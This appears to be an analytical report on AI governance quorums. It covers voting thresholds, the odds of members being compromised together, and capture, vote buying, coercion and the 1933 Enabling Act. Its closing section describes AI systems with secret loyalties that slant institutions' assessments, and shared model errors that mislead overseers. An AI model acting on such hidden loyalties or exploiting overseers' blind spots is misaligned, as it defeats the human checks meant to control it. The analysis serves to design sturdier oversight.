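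A state with three votes would also change the calculation for everyone else, because f would have to count votes rather than members. Compromising that government alone would be enough to block everything. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect each government to make its representatives vote together.

Letting a large majority overrule one state has some merit. Aarne and Petrie note that it could help prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that states might accept it if they were unsure which of them it would be used against. States seem most likely to accept it early on, before any of them has a clear lead.

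### What happens if nobody agrees

A high voting threshold makes change difficult, so its effect on safety depends on whether an action is forbidden or allowed by default. If the action is forbidden until the members approve it, a five-of-seven rule means that five compromised members are needed to force it through against the wishes of the rest. If it is allowed until the members restrict it, three are enough to keep it legal. Requiring all seven members to agree would raise the first number to seven, but it would also let a single compromised member block any restriction.

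This matters even if nobody is compromised. If the seven members are ranked from most to least cautious, a new permission passes under five-of-seven once the third most cautious member accepts it, because the four less cautious members will already have signed. A new restriction passes only when the fifth most cautious member is convinced. Under unanimity, a permission needs the agreement of the most cautious member, and a restriction needs that of the least cautious. Adding members under this rule tends to make restrictions harder to pass, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high tolerance for risk.

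The default also determines what happens when a message fails to arrive. Petrie and colleagues argue that the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to give it a licence that expires, so that it stops unless the licence is renewed, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. Malkhi and Reiter describe a similar weakness in databases of public keys, where a faulty server can hide a key's cancellation by ignoring the update.

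Some proposals would forbid large computations by default. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run only workloads a verifier has approved with a signature, although checking the workloads might require extensive access to a developer's algorithms. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ruleset that bans everything above a moderate amount of computation, then adds exceptions for work that appears safe. They think governments might accept this after a major accident that convinced them the danger was real but left its extent uncertain.

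They also consider a "ratchet", under which the rules could only become more permissive. Every change would then be a permission, so owners would not have to fear abusive new restrictions, and high thresholds would favour caution. But work below the computation limit would be allowed from the start, and better algorithms could eventually make some of it dangerous. Nobody could lower the limit under a strict ratchet, and even without one, lowering it would be a new restriction, which any three of the seven members could block.

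## How likely is it that enough members fail together?

If members were compromised independently, five of seven would almost never be compromised at once. The risk becomes serious when members share a weakness, all rely on the same misleading evidence, or stay compromised for years without anyone noticing. There is no working AI quorum to measure, so the inputs here are illustrative, and the results mainly show which assumptions matter.

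### Seven independent members

Suppose each of seven members has a 5% chance of being compromised when a dangerous request arrives, and one member's compromise makes no other's more likely. The chance that five particular members are compromised and the other two are not is 0.05⁵ × 0.95². There are 21 ways to choose the five. Adding the cases of six and seven gives

P(five or more) = 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006,

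or about 6 in a million. If the threshold were four, the case of exactly four would count too. That adds 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or about 188 in a million, and brings the total to about 190 in a million. Blocking is far easier. The chance that at least three members are compromised is about 0.4%, some 600 times the chance of five.

The figure of 6 in a million assumes that every honest member refuses. If each honest member instead has a 10% chance of approving the dangerous request by mistake, and compromised members always approve it, the chance of a corrupt approval is about 900 in a million, 150 times higher. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, only one or two members are compromised, and honest members supply the other signatures by mistake.

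### The price of a higher threshold

Honest members also make the opposite mistake. If each wrongly refuses a safe request 10% of the time, again independently, the chance that at least five of seven approve is

21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.97.

Under unanimity it is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

| Threshold (of 7) | Chance that compromised members can authorise alone | Safe requests approved |
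|---|---|---|
| 4 | 190 in a million | 99.7% |
| 5 | 6 in a million | 97% |
| 6 | 0.1 in a million | 85% |
| 7 | 0.0008 in a million | 48% |

Going from five signatures to six removes a risk of about 6 in a million and stops another 12% of safe requests. If there is one dangerous attempt for every safe request, and honest members always refuse the dangerous ones, the change is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be at least 21,000 times as bad as losing a safe request. A catastrophe may well be that bad, but some safe requests also matter a great deal, such as one to repair a defective safety rule.

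A hostile member causes more safe requests to be refused. If one of the seven members refuses everything, a five-of-seven scheme approves about 89% of safe requests, and if two do, it approves 59%. A scheme that requires unanimity would approve none in either case.

These figures also hold only if members decide independently. If all seven members read the same test report and always reached the same conclusion, they would approve 90% of safe requests under any threshold.

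### One cause, several members

Now add a 1% chance that something compromises all seven members together, such as a flaw in a signing device that they all use. The chance that at least five are compromised becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.010006,

or about 1%. With a threshold of four it is 1.02%, and with unanimity it is 1.00%. Raising the threshold from four to seven makes independent compromise about 250,000 times less likely to succeed, yet it hardly changes the total.

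Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A power station might install several pumps so that one can fail safely, then find that the same bad batch of oil has stopped them all. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure probability, p, into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. When the shared cause strikes, every component fails. For a quorum with threshold k, this gives roughly

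P(k or more compromised) ≈ βp + P(k or more compromised separately).

If p is 5% and β is 20%, the shared part is 1%, as in the example above, except that the 1% is now included in the 5% instead of added to it. Even if β were only 1%, the risk for a five-of-seven quorum would be about 500 in a million, more than 80 times the figure under full independence. For a designer assessing a quorum's safety, β therefore matters more than the exact value of p.

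The beta-factor model is pessimistic in one respect, because real shared causes often leave some components working. The alpha-factor model allows for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe it as one of the two main methods in risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants. For a group of m components, it counts the failure events in which exactly k failed, nₖ, and divides by all failure events:

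αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

For seven institutions, α₅ + α₆ + α₇ would be the share of compromise events that reached at least five members. The US nuclear database that Ma and colleagues use contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. In 69 of them, about one in six, the whole group failed completely.

A single event can greatly increase the risk of a compromised quorum even if it compromises too few members to form one. In the earlier example with seven members, suppose there is a 1% chance that one cause compromises all three members of bloc A. An attacker would then need only two of the other four, and the chance of having them is about 1.4% if each is still compromised independently with probability 5%. The overall risk rises from 6 to about 146 in a million.

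Some causes of failure are much more likely than others to affect several components at once. Ma and colleagues report that, for one class of pump failure, an estimated 1.1% or so of failures disable both pumps in a pair. The figure is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Something similar probably holds for institutions. One official taking a bribe is fairly weak evidence that the other six members are compromised, but a flaw in one member's signing device probably affects everyone who bought the same model.

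The likelihood of common-cause failures is hard to estimate even in the nuclear industry. The database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will get harder as failures become rarer. An AI quorum would start with no failure record and might make only a few decisions a year, so its β could remain a guess for decades.

Individual probabilities and pairwise correlations do not determine how a whole group behaves, as Kaniovski (2008) points out in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. In the example with a 1% common cause on top of the 5%, each member's total risk is 5.95% and the correlation between any two members is about 0.16. A different pattern of dependence, with no extra correlation among larger groups, has the same individual risk and pairwise correlation, so an audit that compared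 members two at a time could not tell the patterns apart. Yet under that pattern the chance that five or more members fail together is about 350 in a million instead of 10,000.

### Compromise that accumulates

The calculations so far take a snapshot, but a stolen key may keep working for years. Suppose each sound member has a 5% chance of becoming compromised every year, and nobody ever notices. After ten years, the chance that a given member is compromised is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of five or more is then

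21 × 0.401⁵ × 0.599² + 7 × 0.401⁶ × 0.599 + 0.401⁷ ≈ 0.10.

The risk is 6 in a million after one year, about 156 in a million after two, 0.8% after five, 10% after ten and 51% after twenty. The failures don't need a common cause. A higher threshold does help here, lowering the ten-year risk to about 2% for six signatures and 0.2% for seven, but it mostly delays the risk.

Over a long enough period, a quorum becomes more likely to be compromised than a single institution. If each institution has a 5% annual risk of compromise, this happens after about 27 years for a quorum of five out of seven members, and after about six years for a blocking group of three. *On the reliability and availability of replicated and rejuvenating systems* finds the same pattern in computer systems exposed to stealthy intrusions, where a group of machines is at least as reliable as one machine only up to a certain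 running time.

Assuming that compromise is constant and permanent is pessimistic. The assumption fits stolen keys and captured regulators better than deception, which may end once the targeted decision is made, or bribery, which lasts at most until the official retires. Someone might also detect the compromise. Still, the calculation shows that the time to detection can matter as much as the threshold.

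Computer scientists keep compromised machines from accumulating by renewing every machine on a schedule. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues describe systems that replace each machine's cryptographic keys, reload a clean copy of its operating system, or do both. If this happens often enough, an attacker can never control enough machines at once, however many intrusions succeed in total. In the seven-member example, a yearly check that removed every compromise would cut the ten-year risk from 10% to about 60 in a million. A check every two years would cut it to about 780 in a million.

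Compromised institutions are harder to restore than compromised computers. Issuing new keys shuts out a thief but not a captured regulator, which would receive a new key and carry on as before. A regulator also cannot be restored from a clean copy, and an inspector sent to look for capture may share the assumptions that made it hard to see.

### Honest members who are wrong together

A quorum can also approve a catastrophe when none of its members are compromised. The usual reason to hope it won't is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 about groups voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the majority in a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority in a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group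 grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of seven is right about 71% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

Condorcet's result applies to simple majorities and needs adjusting for a higher threshold. If seven members each recognise a safe request 60% of the time, at least five of them would approve it only 42% of the time. If the scheme grew but still required five-sevenths of its members to approve, adding members would make it approve safe requests more often only if each member approved more than about 71% of them.

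The larger problem is that members may make the same error even when a secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal independence, where members don't influence each other's opinions, from probabilistic independence, where one member's opinion gives no information about another's. Jurors who never meet may still all be more lenient on a sunny day. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives more serious examples of common causes, including shared evidence, concepts and methods. Seven safety institutes could vote without communicating and still make the same error because they all learned to test AI models from the same manual.

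*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share evidence. In its model, jurors judge the evidence independently, but the evidence may be misleading. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and heard that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, we would naturally infer that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh juror would probably vote to acquit too. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but it doesn't improve the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than certainty.

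Applied to the seven-member quorum, suppose every member is honest and interprets the evidence correctly 90% of the time. If the evidence about a dangerous request is never misleading, the chance that five or more approve it is about 0.02%. If the evidence makes the request look safe 5% of the time, the chance becomes

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 0.049,

or almost 5%. Unanimity would reduce it to about 2.4%, but for an odd reason. When the evidence is misleading, the quorum is saved only if somebody misreads it, and unanimity gives each of the seven a chance to do so. The same misreadings would stop more than half of all safe requests.

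Shared evidence also makes a unanimous vote less reassuring. Suppose safe and dangerous requests are equally common. If seven members each judged correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, the odds that a unanimously approved request was safe would be 9⁷ to 1, or nearly five million to one. If they instead shared evidence that misled them 5% of the time, whether the request was safe or dangerous, Dietrich and List's formula gives odds of only 19 to 1, and a thousand more approvals would not improve them.

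Weaker forms of dependence do less damage. Krishna Ladha showed in the 1990s that the benefits of a larger group survive if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain limit. Kaniovski explains that this limit becomes stricter as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves a related result for very large groups. They can still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how far their votes move together) becomes small as the group grows. A quorum of seven states cannot rely on this, because adding an eighth state does not make the first seven less alike.

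In small groups, adding members can even make the majority less accurate. Kaniovski gives a formula for one simple kind of correlation. If each member is right 60% of the time and the correlation between any two is 0.2, a majority vote is right 61.9% of the time among three members, 61.3% among five and 59.4% among seven, which is slightly worse than one member alone. Kaniovski also constructs a different pattern of dependence in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy, so the size of the loss depends on the pattern of dependence that produces the correlation.

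Members' votes may well be independent once the evidence and methods they share are held fixed, but the theorem then requires each member to be right more often than not in every set of circumstances, including those with forged documents or a test that measures the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. People who judge well on average can still be wrong most of the time about a particular kind of confusing case. A quorum over AI would probably see an unusually large number of such cases, because its members would be judging systems that nobody had built before.

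A weaker theorem still holds, which assumes only that circumstances favour good judgement more often than they hinder it to the same degree. It implies that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups" (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012). That supports having several members, but their circumstances limit how reliable the group can become, and a quorum can raise that limit only by changing what its members see. If each institution ran its own tests with its own methods, their errors would be closer to the independent ones that Condorcet assumed. Two inspectors who check the same code against the same approved list, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, are much more like jurors in one courtroom, who all see the same evidence.

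### When somebody chooses the members

All these calculations treat compromise as random. An adversary who wants five signatures will look for the five easiest to get, and that changes which improvements are worth making.

Suppose two of the seven members become impossible to compromise while the other five stay at 5%. On the random model, the risk falls from 6 in a million to 0.05⁵, or about 0.3 in a million, because all five remaining members must now fail together. But if those two were already the hardest to corrupt, an adversary who chooses its targets never needed them, and corrupting a quorum is no harder than before. Against such an adversary, the quorum's strength depends on its fifth-weakest member, who is the hardest one the adversary has to corrupt.

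Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt on a member has a 5% chance of success and failures go unnoticed, twenty attempts on each member have the same effect as twenty years of random exposure, and the chance of obtaining five signatures is 51%. An adversary can also choose the order of attack. In the model of scheduled renewal mentioned above, from *On the reliability and availability of replicated and rejuvenating systems*, the optimal attacker always targets the healthy machine furthest from its next renewal, so that each success lasts as long as possible. A published calendar of audits would help an attacker choose institutions in the same way.

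Common causes of failure are also more dangerous when an adversary is looking for them. A flaw with a 1% chance of accidentally exposing every key in a given year is a small risk, but it is an adversary's obvious first target because one successful attack replaces five. Similarly, if tests happen to mislead in 5% of cases, a developer who wants approval for a dangerous system can improve those odds by submitting the system that the tests are worst at judging. An adversary who already controls three members can also wait for a request that two honest members are inclined to approve anyway.

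## How can enough institutions be captured, bought or coerced?

An adversary that wants five signatures can make institutions dependent on it, choose their leaders, bribe them or threaten them. It can instead change the rules about whose signature counts. The evidence for these methods comes from ordinary regulation, economic theory and political history.

### Dependence on the companies

Capture requires less wrongdoing than bribery or coercion. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that it often happens without corruption, through unequal expertise, people moving between regulators and industry, and control of the agenda. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that encourage capture, all of which AI meets: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who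 realise they don't understand the technology turn to experts, who often work for the companies with the most at stake.

An institution in an AI quorum would need developers' test results to judge a request, and perhaps their computers to repeat the tests. It would recruit from the same small pool of engineers as the developers, and some of its staff would hope to return to industry on a higher salary. If developers' fees paid for its work, refusing too many requests might shrink its budget.

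*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 expert interviews about how the industry influences policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them. Companies do this by steering attention towards some problems and away from others, or by setting the measures that everyone else then uses. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and managing information in nine. These are experts' impressions rather than measurements, and they concern policy in general, not decisions about particular AI systems.

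*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's methods. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found former policymakers advising or working for major AI companies, large political donations, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. The evidence that companies try to influence officials is much better than the evidence on how often this changes a decision.

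The risk to a quorum depends on whether a method of influence reaches its members one at a time or all together. Hiring away an official weakens one institution, but designing the standard test for dangerous abilities could influence all seven, which makes it a common cause. Agenda-setting, the channel the experts mentioned most often, can work the same way.

A recent American arrangement shows how little information outside institutions might receive. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical opinion column, describes a pact that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The pact encourages companies to hire external auditors, but the auditors report to each company's own board, and no public authority receives their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies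 report incidents. If that body held a seat in a quorum, the companies would not need to capture it, because it would already be theirs.

Groups other than developers could also try to capture the institutions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists many established groups whose interests AI could threaten, including lawyers, universities, healthcare providers and media companies. These groups would usually want a regulator to refuse a release, so they would need to capture only enough institutions to block approval, whereas a developer seeking a release would need a full quorum.

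### Filling the seats

Appointing loyalists can be faster than capturing institutions, and it is often legal. Suppose all seven members are agencies of one country, whose heads serve seven-year terms, with one term ending each year. A government that fills every vacancy with a loyalist has a blocking group after three years and a quorum after five. If it can dismiss the heads at will, it could have both within days.

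Some appointees will sincerely share the government's views. They are not strictly compromised, because they still use their own judgement. But five approvals from people chosen for agreeing with each other protect much less than five independent approvals.

A government can also keep an institution and change its purpose. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of the United States, where a new administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI and turned the government's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a different remit. A quorum that had given the safety institute a seat would then have had a member with a different purpose.

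The same paper warns that a powerful regulator could itself become a threat by using safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demanding secret access to their systems, or punishing firms that had fallen out of political favour. A government that controlled five seats could approve its own dangerous projects and refuse everyone else's.

International membership makes this harder, because each state normally fills its own seat. In the earlier example with two blocs, bloc A would still need friendly leaders in both C and D. An election or coup in each country might bring such leaders to power without anyone breaking the quorum's rules.

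### Buying a quorum for almost nothing

Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing five institutions can cost almost nothing, although it would seem to cost more than bribing one.

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours jointly own a green space, which a developer wants to buy for a very low price and cover with houses. The neighbours will decide by majority vote, and the sale would leave each of them worse off by θ. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus θ if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour then does best by voting yes. Since two votes are enough and all three vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the developer wins the vote for three pennies.

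The trick also works on a five-of-seven quorum. Suppose each member would lose L if a company released a dangerous AI system. A buyer promises every member a small payment, s, for approving, plus L if exactly five members approve. The result for each member depends on what the other six do:

| Others who approve | Result if this member refuses | Result if this member approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | s |
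| 4 | 0 | −L + L + s = s |
| 5 or 6 | −L | −L + s |

In every row, a member is better off by s if they approve, so all seven approve. The release would still have gone ahead if any one of them had refused, so nobody earns the large payment. The buyer spends 7s in total, and each member receives a trivial bribe and loses L.

A single institution with sole authority would cost more to bribe, because its approval is always decisive and it would demand at least L. Adding members to the quorum doesn't help, and neither does raising the threshold to six, because seven approvals would still be one more than needed. Requiring unanimity defeats the trick, because every approval is then decisive and the buyer would owe about 7L.

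Dal Bó suggests that this helps explain why political favours are often so cheap, citing American data in which interest groups received benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spent. The union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who was convicted of jury tampering in 1964, seems to have understood part of this logic. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* concludes from a witness's testimony that Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects their own vote to make little difference, and so will accept a smaller bribe.

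The theory makes demanding assumptions. Members must believe that the buyer would pay L if it ever had to, and they must care only about the outcome. If approving also carries a personal penalty, c, such as a guilty conscience or the risk of prison, whatever the other members do, the buyer must pay at least c to each member it bribes. It would need to bribe six members so that none was decisive, which would cost about 6c. Punishing corrupt officials therefore raises the price of a quorum, but making the disaster worse for its members does not, because the total does not depend on L.

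The buyer must also be able to reward decisive votes differently from other votes, as Dal Bó emphasises. If it could offer only a fixed price for each approval, any three members offered less than L could block the release by refusing together, so the buyer would have to offer L to at least five. Members could also protect themselves with a binding agreement to refuse. An informal promise would not be enough, because each member would still gain by breaking it.

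Digital signatures would help the buyer by showing exactly who approved. But if the executor acts as soon as it receives five signatures, each of the five signatories is decisive. To avoid this, the buyer would have to collect at least six signatures before submitting any. Ordinary bribery may be enough anyway, since the official who controls an institution's key might personally bear only a tiny part of L.

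### Regulators who each know less

Dividing authority can make corruption harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies regulators who might make corrupt deals with the firm they oversee. A regulator who knows everything about the firm can work out what a favour is worth to it. If two regulators each know only part, neither can be sure how much the firm would pay, and asking for too much risks a refusal. Each therefore has less room to profit from its position, and both are easier to keep honest.

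This result requires the regulators to make only safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. It may not hold if they are willing to risk refusal by asking for a higher price. Separation can also be inefficient. In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that having two regulators instead of one reduced both the firm's profit from its private information and the efficiency of the outcome.

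A plain five-of-seven scheme would gain little from this kind of separation, because all seven members receive the same file and answer the same question. One institution could instead test the model while another inspected the data centre and a third examined the company's security. But members who saw only their own part would be less able to judge the whole action, and a dishonest developer could deceive them more easily.

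### Threats

A threat can take fewer resources than a bribe, because the person making it doesn't have to carry it out if it works. But coercion requires power over the target. A company can't arrest a foreign regulator, but a government can arrest its own officials, and a large state can threaten a smaller one's trade. A government that controls the police could threaten every quorum member within its borders on the same day.

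In 1933 Germany's government combined threats with promises and changes of procedure, and the case is unusually well documented. On 23 March the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* explains that passing it required two-thirds of all deputies to attend and a two-thirds majority in the vote.

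### The Enabling Act

The election of 5 March had produced 647 deputies. Hitler's National Socialists and their nationalist partners had 341 of them, a majority but far short of two-thirds. The Social Democrats had 120, the Communists 81 and the Catholic Centre Party 73.

The government first reduced the number of opponents who could attend. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and the next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree suspending basic rights, which the government used to arrest its opponents. According to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, by the day of the vote all 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or in exile, and 26 Social Democrats had been arrested or had fled. At the start of the sitting, the remaining deputies rejected a motion to release ten Social Democrats from custody.

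These absences made the Act much harder to block:

| | If all 647 had voted | Among the 538 who did vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against needed to block the Act | 216 | 180 |
| Votes held by Social Democrats and Communists | 201 | 94 |
| Further votes needed | 15 | 86 |

If every deputy had been present, the Social Democrats and Communists would have needed 15 votes from other parties to stop the Act. Given the actual attendance that day, even the whole Centre Party voting against it would not have been enough without additional votes from other parties.

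Opponents could have blocked the Enabling Act more easily by walking out than by voting against it. The constitution required 432 deputies to be present. If the 94 Social Democrats had stayed away, 444 would have remained, and thirteen more absences would have prevented a valid vote. The documents collected in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 2010) show that Hitler's ministers had foreseen this. On 7 March Hermann Göring, a minister who also presided over the Reichstag, proposed changing the rules of procedure to penalise deputies who left to prevent a quorum. On 15 March he suggested that expelling some Social Democrats from the chamber could also help secure the majority.

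The governing parties proposed a rule that would let the president of the Reichstag exclude deputies who were absent without leave, unless they were seriously ill, and would count anyone liable to exclusion as present. Deputies who walked out would therefore still have counted towards the 432 needed for a quorum. The committee on procedure declared that the rule did not amend the constitution, and the Reichstag adopted it a few hours before passing the Enabling Act. The government did not need the rule, because the Social Democrats who were still free attended and voted against the Act.

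The government also used threats and assurances to seek the Centre Party's support. Göring had suggested telling the party that all its civil servants would lose their posts unless it supported the Act. On 22 March Hitler told its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, that civil servants who belonged to the party would be safe, and gave assurances about the courts, churches and schools. He also said that if the Act failed, the government would use emergency powers to carry out its plans anyway. The next morning Kaas warned the party's deputies that refusal would have unpleasant consequences and that the government would get its way by other means.

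This is close to the reasoning in Dal Bó's model. A party that doubts its refusal can change the outcome has little reason to accept the consequences of refusing. The Centre Party never received the promised written confirmation of Hitler's assurances, and the government broke most of them. The Bundestag describes the negotiations as deceptive, though Morsey maintains that the deputies of the middle-class parties understood the significance of their vote.

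The Reichstag met in an opera house surrounded by the SA and SS, the National Socialists' paramilitary forces. It passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. According to the Bundestag, the Act would have had a two-thirds majority even if the Communists had been able to vote. The exclusions therefore did not decide the result, but they had weakened the opposition that the Centre Party might have joined.

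The Act also needed approval from the Reichsrat, which represented the governments of the German states. The February decree allowed the national government to take over state powers, and Hitler's vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, already ran Prussia, the largest state, as a national commissioner. The Reichsrat approved the Act unanimously that evening. The national government had gained control of the states that cast the votes, so this second check only appeared to be independent.

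The Act was supposed to expire in 1937. By then the Reichstag contained only one party, and it renewed the Act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The expiry date gave no protection once the government controlled the body that could renew the Act. In the twelve years after the Act passed, the Reichstag adopted seven laws and the government adopted 986.

### Changing who counts

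The German attendance requirement was fixed at 432 members, so arresting opponents did not lower it, and the government had to change the definition of "present" instead. The voting requirement was a share of those present, so each missing opponent made it easier to meet.

An AI quorum would have to set its threshold as either a fixed number of signatures or a fixed share of its members. Suppose an adversary controls four of seven members, one short of the five it needs, but a simple majority can change the membership. If the threshold stays at five signatures, the four can admit one ally and then authorise anything. If the threshold is always five-sevenths of the current members, rounded up, they can expel two opponents, which leaves five members and lowers the threshold to four. Under either rule, the adversary needs to control only four of the original seven members to authorise a catastrophic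 action.

Other procedural changes could have the same effect. Members might lower the threshold, treat silence as approval, or let a small committee act alone in an emergency, much as the director-general can under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Controlling membership, procedure or emergency powers can be more useful to an adversary than controlling votes, because a bribed vote may produce only one approval, while control of the rules can produce a quorum for every later decision. If the rules are less strongly protected than the action, an adversary has reason to attack the rules first.

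The comparison with Germany is imperfect because Hitler's government already controlled the police and had a parliamentary majority. Morsey treats the February decree as the regime's real constitution and the Act as the formal legality it wanted. If a quorum controlled AI chips, the need for valid approvals might be the main obstacle to a dangerous action, so corrupting the approval process could matter more than it did in 1933.

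A single government could also arrest or intimidate all the German deputies. If an AI quorum consisted of several major states, none of them could simply arrest the others' officials. A quorum of seven agencies from one country would be much closer to the German case. Hitler also needed many loyal people to make arrests and intimidate opponents, and advanced AI might reduce that need.

The Bundestag notes that it is still disputed whether the Act was adopted constitutionally. The people who carried out the new laws could have questioned this, but an executor that only counts signatures would accept approvals even from a manipulated list of members. If those approvals authorised the release of a model's weights, a later court ruling could not bring the copies back.

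## How could AI compromise several institutions at once?

Bribes, threats and the appointment of allies need people to arrange them, and they usually reach institutions one at a time. AI could remove both limits. Copies of one system could advise officials, replace them, argue with them or break into their computers in all seven institutions on the same day. AI could therefore be the kind of common cause that weakens a quorum most. The evidence for this is uneven, and none of it comes from institutions deciding together on a catastrophic action.

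### The same adviser in seven offices

An institution that had to approve a training run might receive thousands of pages of code and test results, and its staff would probably use a language model to read them. If all seven members used the same model, one error in its assessment could mislead them all. Using models from different companies would help only if those models made different mistakes.

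Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

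Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. The figures also don't directly measure the risk for a quorum. If the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong always agree, so the risk depends on how often they are wrong about the same request.

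Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that addresses this. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Even if their errors are independent, they will give the same answer 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The measure therefore compares the agreement observed, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

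κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5. When one was wrong, the other would also be wrong 55% of the time, instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular leading models became more similar on this measure as the models became more capable.

They also had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key, which is roughly what a member's AI would do when checking a developer's AI. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

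Kim and colleagues simulated something closer to several institutions judging the same case. Up to 20 employers ranked job applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference is legitimate, since a weak applicant may deserve rejection everywhere, but the simulation shows how similar different models' decisions can be.

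These experiments show that changing supplier does not make an AI adviser independent. It is conjecture that models would share errors about catastrophic risks, where nobody has correct answers to check against. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. A developer might also exploit shared errors by presenting its results in a way that had already misled one popular model and hoping it would mislead the others too.

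### Staff who serve somebody else

Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting leaders replace these people with obedient AI systems.

The authors distinguish two kinds of loyalty. An AI system with a *singular loyalty* openly obeys one leader or a small group. This could happen without a plot, for example if a president insisted that the government's AI systems give priority to presidential orders. A system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The authors worry most about a case in which the head of an AI company replaces employees with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually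 governments and armed forces buy the secretly loyal systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about coups, but their argument also applies to a quorum of institutions. If AI systems loyal to an institution's head did most of its work, a briber would need to win over only the head, and few human employees would be left to object or alert the press. Such loyalty would still compromise only one institution at a time, unless one government controlled several members of the quorum.

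AI systems with secret loyalties could compromise many members at once. If five of the seven used systems from the same developer, that developer might be able to slant all five assessments, including those of its own requests. The officials who signed would not have been bribed or threatened, and they might believe that their institutions had reached five separate judgements.

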